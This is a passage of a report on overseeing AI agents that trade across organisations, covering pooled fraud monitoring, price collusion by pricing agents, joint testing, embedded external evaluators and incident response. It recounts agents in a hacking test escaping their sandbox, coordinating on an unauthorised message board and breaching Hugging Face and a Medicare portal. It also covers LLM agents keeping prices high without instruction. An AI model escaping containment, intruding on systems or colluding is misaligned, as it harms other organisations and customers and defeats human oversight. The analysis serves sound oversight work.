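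Whether 30 messages is alarming depends on how many are normal. Honest sellers sometimes change banks, so suppose each manufacturer usually sees one of these messages a week. If the messages arrive independently, a manufacturer will see three or more in about 8% of weeks, which is too common to justify an investigation. A total of 30 or more across all ten manufacturers would happen by chance less than once in a million weeks.

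The companies also need a new threshold for the pooled count. If they kept it at ten, the alarm would sound in more than half of all weeks, because the normal total is ten. Under the same assumptions, a threshold of 20 would produce a false alarm only about once every five and a half years. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent, because events are not always independent. A merger between two banks, for example, could make many honest sellers change accounts at once.

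Duplicates can also distort the total. If a manufacturer and its software vendor both report the same messages, 30 reports may represent only 15 messages. Shared task identifiers would let an analyst remove the duplicates, which is a good reason to set up joint records before pooled monitoring.

### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Competing pricing systems can cause a harm that one company's records may not reveal. Each seller's software can follow its instructions and set a profitable price, while customers pay more because none of the sellers is competing hard.

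Pricing software can reduce price competition even when the sellers have no agreement. If one seller cuts its price and its rival's software matches the cut within minutes, the first seller gains few customers and both earn less on each sale. Software that learns from this experience may stop cutting prices.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in pricing behaviour, such as changing prices more often and responding faster to rivals. Adoption raised average margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did.

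If the software had simply predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The increase also began about a year after both stations adopted the software, which is consistent with it gradually learning to avoid price cuts. The evidence is indirect because the researchers could not inspect the software. The evidence also predates agents built on large language models.

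*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested such agents in a simulated market. Two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each saw earlier prices and its own results, and could write notes for its next turn. The researchers did not tell the agents to collude or let them send each other messages. Prices still settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above. Some of the agents' notes mentioned a wish to avoid price wars.

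The experiment used a simple market and a model that developers have since surpassed, so its results do not establish how current agents would behave among hundreds of real sellers. It still shows why auditing one company's instructions might miss the problem. An instruction to maximise long-term profit is ordinary, and both agents could sign accurate records of every price they set.

The manufacturer might encounter this when five valve suppliers' agents all raise their quotes by 8%. Steel may have become more expensive, or the agents may have stopped undercutting one another. One buyer has too few quotes to tell which. An analyst with quotes from many buyers and data on material costs could check whether prices rose faster than costs and whether rivals immediately matched any price cut.

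High prices alone would not prove that anyone had broken the law. Competition law generally prohibits agreements and coordinated practices between rivals, but companies can arrive at similar prices independently. Pooled monitoring can identify a market that deserves investigation, but an authority would still have to establish how the prices came about.

### Ways to pool the evidence

Companies can send their records to a central monitor, share summaries, or keep the records and answer a monitor's questions.

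| Method | What leaves each company | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central collection | Detailed records | Finding unexpected patterns and removing duplicates | One breach could expose everyone's records |
| Shared summaries | Counts or descriptions of known patterns | Regular checks for familiar problems | The summaries may omit the detail that matters |
| Queries to participants | Answers to particular questions | Following up a suspicion without moving the records | Companies may answer late, inconsistently or falsely |

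Germany collects petrol prices centrally. Stations have to report price changes to the competition authority, which makes the prices available to consumer apps. This works because the data are simple and drivers can see the prices anyway. A manufacturer would be far less willing to hand over records of its negotiations with suppliers.

Shared summaries are enough to find the bank account fraud if the ten companies count the same thing. The banks in the Swift trial pooled fraud patterns in a similar way. But summaries are poor at finding a new kind of fraud, because somebody has to decide in advance what to count.

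The companies can even calculate a total without revealing their individual counts. Suppose three companies have each seen three suspicious messages. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one company adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. The companies might then report 33, 23 and −47. No single figure reveals a company's count, but the random numbers cancel when the figures are added, giving the correct total of nine.

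With that method, the total is wrong if one company fails to report, unless the others can remove that company's random numbers. The monitor also cannot tell which company has an unusual count, or remove duplicates when two companies report the same message.

Queries are more flexible. After an alarm, the monitor could ask each company how many of the suspicious messages named the same bank account. The companies would need common definitions, and staff or software to answer quickly. They would also need to block combinations of questions that reveal one participant's data. If the monitor asks for total orders from all buyers, and then for the total excluding the manufacturer, it can subtract one from the other to find the manufacturer's orders.

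It makes sense for most groups to share summaries routinely and run queries after an alarm. Central collection is easier to justify when the information is already public or when a regulator needs to find patterns that nobody has defined yet.

### Trade secrets and personal data

Companies have good reason to worry about what joint records and pooled monitoring disclose. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a task identifier shared with another organisation can reveal that a larger task exists and roughly how large it is. The list of delegations can identify everyone who worked on the task earlier. A supplier might learn from this list that the manufacturer is also talking to a design firm and a patent lawyer.

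One proposal is to replace the list at the company's boundary with a code that only the company can translate. A shared log can store fingerprints instead of conversations, and companies can encrypt identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them. These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it, because even a log entry that contains only a fingerprint shows when an interaction took place.

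The danger is greater for individuals. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. She is particularly concerned about identifiers that let services connect a person's activities in different parts of their life. Using a different identifier with each service would help but would also make the combined record harder to assemble.

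A reasonable compromise is to keep identifiers separate by default and let an independent auditor link them after a specific complaint or alarm. For household purchases, pooled counts should leave out customers' identities, and the monitor should withhold any count small enough to identify one person.

### Helping competitors coordinate

Information that exposes a cartel can also help run one. Sellers can keep prices high more easily if they can see each other's secret discounts, because they can respond immediately.

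In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, in order to encourage competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year. They considered other explanations, such as higher costs, and concluded that publication had probably made it easier for the firms to coordinate.

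Suppliers should therefore never receive one another's current prices through a monitoring scheme. An independent analyst could examine the prices and release only old averages that cover many sellers. Delay protects price data but would make a fraud warning useless, so the two need separate channels. The marketplace can immediately warn every buyer about a suspicious bank account without telling them what anyone paid for valves.

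This objection is decisive against a shared price database that suppliers can search, but weak against pooled warnings about fraud, which don't help sellers set prices. Manufacturers, as buyers, also need some caution, since they could use pooled quotes to agree on the most they will pay.

### The operator's power

Whoever runs the monitor will know more about the market than any participant. A marketplace that also sells valves could use its competitors' records to undercut them, or treat a rival's agent as suspicious and suspend it. Participants that depend on the marketplace for sales might be reluctant to complain.

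An independent operator would have less reason to do this. The agreement could restrict the operator to named purposes, require it to record every search it makes, and let participants have those records audited. Companies that fear a dishonest log operator can register important records with several logs, as Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest, and check that the versions match.

The participants have to fund an independent operator, and the largest contributors may expect influence over it. The operator may also know too little about valve purchasing to tell fraud from a seasonal rush. Participants could lend it specialists, but should keep them away from the records of their employers' competitors. For a small group that only wants to count suspicious messages, the calculation with random numbers may be cheaper than setting up a trusted institution.

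### Who acts on an alarm

A monitor can detect a problem and still have no authority to stop it. The participants should decide in advance who may act on each kind of alarm, because the useful response time varies widely. They might start with something like this:

| Alarm | First action | Who may take it | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable payment fraud | Hold payments to the suspicious account | Each buyer | One hour |
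| Probable payment fraud | Suspend the seller's account | Marketplace operator | One hour |
| The same ordering error at many companies | Require human approval for new orders | Each deployer | Four hours |
| The same ordering error at many companies | Restore the previous version of the software | Vendor | One day |
| Possible coordination on prices | Preserve the data and refer the case | Independent monitor, to the competition authority | One week |

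The monitor's reporting schedule has to match these targets. If the 30 fraudulent messages arrive evenly over seven days, the total passes the threshold of 20 on the fifth day. Daily reports would raise the alarm that evening, and weekly reports two days later. If a stolen payment can disappear within an hour, the companies need to report suspicious messages as they arrive.

A fast response should be temporary and narrow. Holding payments to one bank account for 24 hours does limited damage if the alarm is false, whereas suspending every agent in the marketplace could stop several factories. The operator should tell the affected seller why it acted and offer a quick review by someone who did not make the decision. An investigation can establish the cause later.

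Suspected price coordination calls for more restraint. Restarting or suspending the agents could destroy evidence, and warning all five suppliers might help them hide what they were doing. While the authority investigates, the manufacturer can invite a new supplier to bid or ask for sealed quotes without proof that the existing suppliers' agents have colluded.

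## Testing the combined system and giving outside evaluators access

Monitoring finds failures among agents that are already trading. Testing can catch some of them earlier, but each company normally tests only its own agent, and two agents that pass separately can still fail when they interact.

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent treats an hour without a reply as a refusal and orders from another seller, while the supplier's agent confirms orders in batches every two hours. The manufacturer tested its agent against a program that replied within seconds, and the supplier tested its own against one that waited all day, so both agents passed. When the two agents deal with each other, the manufacturer can end up with 800 valves instead of 400, because its agent orders from a second seller before the first one confirms.

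The manufacturer cannot find this fault on its own, because it has no copy of the supplier's agent and cannot reset the supplier's ordering system between trials. Test messages to the live agent might cause the warehouse to ship real goods. The supplier has good reason not to hand over a copy, since a buyer could practise on it until it found the wording that produced the largest discount. Reid and colleagues list evaluating multi-agent systems among the gaps in the methods and infrastructure that other controls depend on.

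### Three ways to test agents together

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated counterparties | How one agent handles many kinds of partner, including dishonest ones | How a particular partner's real agent behaves |
| Test between two organisations | Whether two real agents agree on orders, timing and limits | Effects that need a third agent, or that appear after either agent changes |
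| Shared test environment | Competition, copying and fraud among many agents | Behaviour that depends on live data or systems that the test leaves out |

Simulation is the easiest method because one team runs both sides and can repeat a negotiation thousands of times. The GPT-4 pricing experiment worked this way. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times more advantage than offering better quality. The manufacturer could check its own agent for this bias without involving any supplier.

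A simulated partner shows only the behaviour its designers thought of. If the manufacturer builds its simulated supplier on the same model as its purchasing agent, the two may also communicate more easily than real trading partners would.

To test how their agents deal with each other, two companies could each connect a copy of their agent to simulated stock and money, while keeping its model and instructions private. They could try slow replies, ambiguous dates and a spending limit that drops partway through a deal. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that no single research team can explore every useful idea for such tests. The exercise showed that competitors can cooperate on testing, but it did not show how two companies' agents would deal with each other, because each company tested the other's models in isolation.

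A shared test environment lets agents from many companies interact. The AI Village, though run by a single organisation, is a small public example of a failure spreading through a group. Several of its agents searched for a contact list that one of them had invented. The operator of a shared environment has to seal it off from the internet, because agents under test have broken into real companies' systems.

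National AI safety institutes have also tested agents jointly. In an exercise their international network published in July 2025, Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The institutes developed common methods for testing an agent, which a shared environment would need, but they did not test agents from different organisations trading with one another.

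Whichever method the companies choose, one successful run is weak evidence that the combined system is reliable. Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's ability to succeed from its reliability, which is how consistently it succeeds over repeated trials. If two agents misunderstand each other in 1% of negotiations, 50 trials have only about a 39% chance of revealing the problem, and the companies need about 300 trials for a 95% chance.

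### Twelve companies and 132 tests a month

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of companies. Twelve companies can form 66 pairs (12 × 11 / 2) and 220 groups of three (12 × 11 × 10 / 6).

Suppose 12 companies each run one agent and update it once a month, on different days. Each update affects 11 pairs of agents, so retesting every affected pair takes 12 × 11 = 132 tests a month. Each of the 66 pairs is tested twice, once after each member's update. Each agent also belongs to 55 groups of three, so retesting the affected groups takes another 12 × 55 = 660 tests a month.

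A shared release day would cut these totals to 66 and 220, because one test could cover several updates. But if a test failed, the companies would have to work out which update caused it, and one late company could hold up the rest.

They can also leave out combinations that matter less. If four of the twelve are buyers and eight are suppliers, only 32 of the 66 pairs trade with each other. Groups with one buyer and two suppliers are worth testing too, because testing them can reveal rival suppliers' agents matching each other's prices.

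| Combinations tested | Number | Monthly tests with separate updates | Monthly tests with one release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 66 | 132 | 66 |
| All groups of three | 220 | 660 | 220 |
| One buyer and one supplier | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| One buyer and two suppliers | 112 | 336 | 112 |

These numbers determine how much notice of an update the participants need. Suppose each test includes several hundred negotiations and takes four hours, and the operator runs the tests one after another. Testing one update in every pair and every group of three takes 264 hours, or 11 days. Testing a buyer's update only with suppliers, singly and two at a time, takes 36 tests and six days. Two weeks' notice would then leave eight days to fix any faults and repeat the tests that failed. The company also has to supply the new version when it gives notice, so that the operator can start testing.

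Longer notice can make test results out of date. With 30 days' notice, all the other companies would probably update their agents between the test and the release. The operator should test each new version against its partners' current agents and the versions they expect to be running on the release date.

If even the shorter list is too long, the companies should start with the pairs that trade most, the orders that are hardest to reverse and the updates that change the most. A new model justifies a full set of tests, while a corrected product description may need only one or two. The operator should also pick some of the remaining combinations at random, because the companies may be wrong about which are risky.

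Shared suppliers can reduce the work further. If the twelve companies use only three vendors' products, there are six possible pairs, including each product with itself. Testing those six first would find many common faults, though each company's own instructions and limits could still cause others.

### What an outside evaluator can see

An outside evaluator could run the shared environment, since it would not compete with any of the participants. The tests would still show only how the agents behaved in the chosen situations. To find out whether the underlying model has a hidden weakness, the evaluator needs access to the developer, which can take several forms.

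| Access | What the evaluator can examine | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The finished product, as a customer sees it | Earlier versions and the model's unfiltered reasoning |
| Deeper model access | Unreleased versions, reasoning or a model without its usual safeguards | How the company trains, uses and monitors the model |
| Internal records | The company's own tests, monitoring and staff surveys | Anything the company did not record or chose not to share |
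| Staff placed inside the company | Training, internal use and the people responsible for them | Whatever the agreement excludes |

Outside evaluators have had deeper access for some years. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and it arranged tests of GPT-5 for risks including deception and cyberattacks. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version before release is too late and too narrow. By then, a developer may already be using a dangerous model internally. The risk also depends on how well the developer monitors the model and responds to warnings, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

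METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, used internal records to review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That part relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and a survey of how its staff used the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had shared some of this evidence during other projects. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the published report.

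Access is also limited by time. When researchers investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, they had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

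### The September pledges and what followed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company with employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

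Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR ten days later. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

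Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information, and Anthropic lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions.

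The METR arrangement has already produced a completed evaluation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

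OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Contact with staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance has to go through OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitoring | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
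| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training and finding faults by studying the inside of a model | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. The clearest evidence comes from the nonprofit Transluce, which writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff were due to start a six-week pilot in early December, with access to a handful of models and some internal tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

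Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion about the pledge. Another critic, the head of a safety research group, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss problems. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The company also allows assessors to ask to speak to other employees. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will test that response better than the pilots.

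### How evaluators lose independence

Payment is the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic's criteria, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), prohibit evaluators from owning shares in the company they assess. Accenture could still have a reason to please Anthropic even if it met this condition.

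METR accepts no payment for assessing risk, although companies give it access to models and credits to run them. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides workspace. Working unpaid removes one incentive to be lenient, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still depends on the developer. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships influenced the project's design, for example by letting companies withdraw silently.

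The developer can also influence who does the evaluation and what they are told. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate reasons to reject someone, but a company could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic. Publishing the number of rejections and the general reasons for them would make this harder.

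Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Apollo's agreement lets it publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps mistaken remarks out of a report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony about itself, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

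An evaluator would be more independent if the developer did not choose or pay it. Several developers could contribute to a common fund, and a separate body could appoint evaluators for fixed terms. That body would face the same problems of funding and expertise as an independent monitor.

### Trade secrets and stolen data

Developers worry that embedded evaluators could take valuable methods to a rival. According to The Indian Express, the parties have discussed having a laboratory's employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. The second measure seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would leave very few experienced evaluators available. Interviews should be exempt from observation, because constant observation would discourage employees from speaking openly.

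Security is a stronger objection, because every organisation that holds sensitive information gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. These incidents are a reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and devices, as OpenAI does, but not to deny access altogether, since evaluators can inspect the material there without taking copies.

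Redactions are harder to settle. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other developers could then learn which safety measures work, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge the evaluators. She doubts that "auditing" is the right approach yet, because companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She would prefer evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do.

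Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims. This makes it easier to tell when an assessment has failed, but the developer's choice of claims could steer evaluators away from its worst problems. Evaluators can combine the approaches by testing the stated claims and reserving some time for their own questions.

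METR's November assessment shows the drawback of protecting secrets by redaction. A training method that would help a competitor may also be the evidence that explains a risk. Secrecy is a strong reason not to publish such a method in full, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a trusted body outside the company's management. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than giving them only to executives, though a regulator would be more independent of the company.

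### What the law can require

The White House accord of 29 September adds to the companies' own promises. Its signatories publicly agreed to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord may already have had some influence, since OpenAI cites it as one reason for its new assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord is voluntary, and because the quoted wording does not specify how much access the auditor should get, a company could appoint one with very little access and still claim to have kept its promise.

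Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. These powers became enforceable in August 2026. They do not require every developer to undergo an evaluation.

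American states are also considering AI audits. Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 both concern outside scrutiny of AI, and the California bill requires auditors to enrol with the state. A company that wants to rely on either bill should check whether it is in force, who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor has a right to see internal records. Without that right, an auditor might be able to check only documents that the developer selected.

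All these arrangements focus on developers and their models. Even an excellent report on the developer's model would not show that the purchasing agent stops waiting after an hour while the supplier's agent replies after two. If the twelve companies want someone to look for such faults, they will have to require joint tests in their marketplace's rules and agree who pays for them.

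## Responding to an incident that crosses organisations

Joint tests will miss some faults, so the companies also need a plan for when an agent does damage in another company's systems. Suppose that on a Saturday night the purchasing agent gets into the part of the supplier's website that holds other customers' prices. The supplier can see the intrusion but may not know who is behind it, and the vendor, which can stop the agent, may not know that anything is wrong.

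A response has six steps, and at each one the company that should act may depend on another for information or help.

| Step | Who has to act | What can go wrong between organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The vendor watches the agent, and the supplier watches its own systems | Each sees part of the event, and neither part looks serious |
| Tell those affected | Whoever finds the problem first | The finder does not know whom the agent affected, or writes to an address that nobody is watching |
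| Stop the agent | The vendor or the manufacturer | The supplier can block the agent's account, but the agent keeps running |
| Preserve records | Every company involved | One company's clean-up destroys evidence that another needs |
| Establish causes | The companies, with an outside investigator for serious cases | The company under investigation controls the evidence |
| Correct the fault | Whoever owns it | One company repairs its part and leaves the underlying problem |

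Two incidents in 2026 put this order to the test. In both, agents that OpenAI was running internally got into another organisation's systems.

The larger incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives a detailed timeline. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they took credentials from Hugging Face, copied private code and gained administrator powers over parts of its systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

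The other incident did less damage but took much longer to come to light. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

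### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to act before its agents reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after another alarm, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took that service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

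Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It adds that the incident-response leaders did not know how significant the agents' messages to one another were.

All of these warnings arose inside one company, so the usual difficulty of seeing into another organisation does not explain why they failed. But that difficulty left Hugging Face unable to protect itself, because it had no way to learn that agents in another organisation's laboratory had been escaping their limits since May.

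Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate serious security alerts from routine ones. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection to earlier that week. The attack had spread over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend cover had been too slow.

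At that point Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Neither company realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

OpenAI made the connection three days later. An alarm on 19 July that seemed unrelated led its staff to files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and those files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI passed this on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* sets the two companies' accounts side by side and shows that each held evidence that meant little until they compared it.

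It is unclear whether Hugging Face had noticed the server's name by 17 July. If it had, one question could have saved three days. A company that runs powerful agents and hears of an attack on a partner should ask both whether it has lost data and whether its own agents could have carried out the attack. The two organisations could then compare server names, account names and times without handing over their full logs.

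### Eighty-three days to tell the government

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of the break-in from OpenAI, which had found it while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. Some accounts give 84 days because they combine the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email.

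The news then took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials.

| Period | Approximate length | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | In OpenAI's records, before its review had found it |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | With OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days | In an unread email |
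| 11 to 19 September | 7.5 days | With Services Australia |

Most public criticism has concerned the email, which OpenAI sent to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that draws on Guardian Australia. Services Australia also has a security centre that operates around the clock, and a phone call there might have saved a day and a half.

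OpenAI has a partial defence, since it used an inbox the agency had set up for security reports, and the agency could have monitored that inbox more closely. But the choice of inbox accounts for less than 2% of the 92 days, while OpenAI's decision to wait after 12 August accounts for almost a third. OpenAI's chief executive met Australia's deputy prime minister during that wait, on 1 September, and they did not discuss the break-in.

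The wording of the email may have caused further delay. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, before explaining what the model had accessed. Services Australia's staff then spent several days confirming that the vulnerability was real. An email headed "our agent entered your system on 19 June" would have shown that this was more than a tip about a possible vulnerability.

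Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish report that draws on the BBC, he explained that staff had regarded the event as a technical problem and wanted to discuss it with their technical counterparts. Kwon accepted that this was not good enough. He said that OpenAI would now notify the affected organisation even before fully understanding what had happened, and that the two would investigate together.

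If OpenAI had followed that policy in August and warned the government within 48 hours, the government would have known by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. Kwon told the committee that the company had met the 48-hour limit for a later break-in, which affected the government of New South Wales. That is encouraging, but it is a single case, reported by the company itself.

An organisation that gives early notice may name the wrong victim, cause needless alarm or reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Hugging Face's disclosure shows how to limit these risks. The company said it did not know who had attacked it or whether the attacker had reached customers' data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens in the meantime, which they could do without knowing the cause.

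The first list of victims may also be too short. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later updated its description of the incident to include limited use of four accounts on outside services. The organisation that sends the first warning therefore has to keep looking for other victims and tell them as it finds them. In the purchasing example, as soon as one supplier complains, the vendor should check whether its agent got into any other suppliers' systems.

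The Australian messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the break-in before they were ready. The two sides can reasonably agree on when to make a public statement, as long as nobody uses that date as a reason to delay warning other people at risk.

### Stopping an agent that someone else runs

Hugging Face could close the way in, replace its credentials and rebuild its machines, but it could not switch off the agents because they were running at OpenAI. The supplier that the purchasing agent buys from would be in the same position. It could protect its website by blocking the manufacturer's account, but the agent might move on to another seller.

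Even OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping its own agents. Its security tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began shutting down the hacking tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, in OpenAI's own systems.

The wider shutdown took ten days. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported closing all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still receiving some traffic. A stop control can miss versions that aren't on the company's list, so a company that keeps many versions of a model needs an up-to-date list before an incident.

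OpenAI has since set itself stricter targets. Its monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing is now the default when staff are unsure, whereas on 27 June the people on call let the test run because they did not think they had to stop it. The rule will interrupt some harmless work, which would be more disruptive for a factory in the middle of its purchasing than for OpenAI during a test.

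The new targets help only when OpenAI's own monitoring finds the problem. If a victim finds it first, as Hugging Face did, the victim needs a way to reach someone with the power to stop the agent. The manufacturer and its vendor should give every regular supplier a phone number that is answered even at weekends, and authorise whoever answers to pause the agent on a plausible complaint. This is harder in open environments, because a stranger may not know which company to call.

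The order of the steps should also be flexible. Telling people comes early so that they can start protecting themselves before the agent's operator has found every running copy. But a company can stop its own agent without anyone's permission, and should never delay doing so to draft a notice. OpenAI was right to start shutting down the tests on 19 July, a day before it knew there was anyone to tell.

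### Records that the agents could alter

Cleaning up can destroy the evidence of what happened. Responders want to delete accounts that an agent created, wipe the machines it entered and remove its files from public view. In July OpenAI's staff did all three, but they saved copies of the files on the outside service before removing them. Those files included the Hugging Face credentials. Without the copies, OpenAI might not have known whom to warn, so saving the records could not wait until the victims had been told.

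Each company has to preserve its own part of the record. For the purchasing agent, the supplier should save its access logs, and the vendor should save the agent's instructions, messages and exact version before it installs a fix. The two companies should agree in advance that a request from either one suspends routine deletion at both. Otherwise the supplier might ask for a record a month later and learn that the vendor's system had erased it on schedule.

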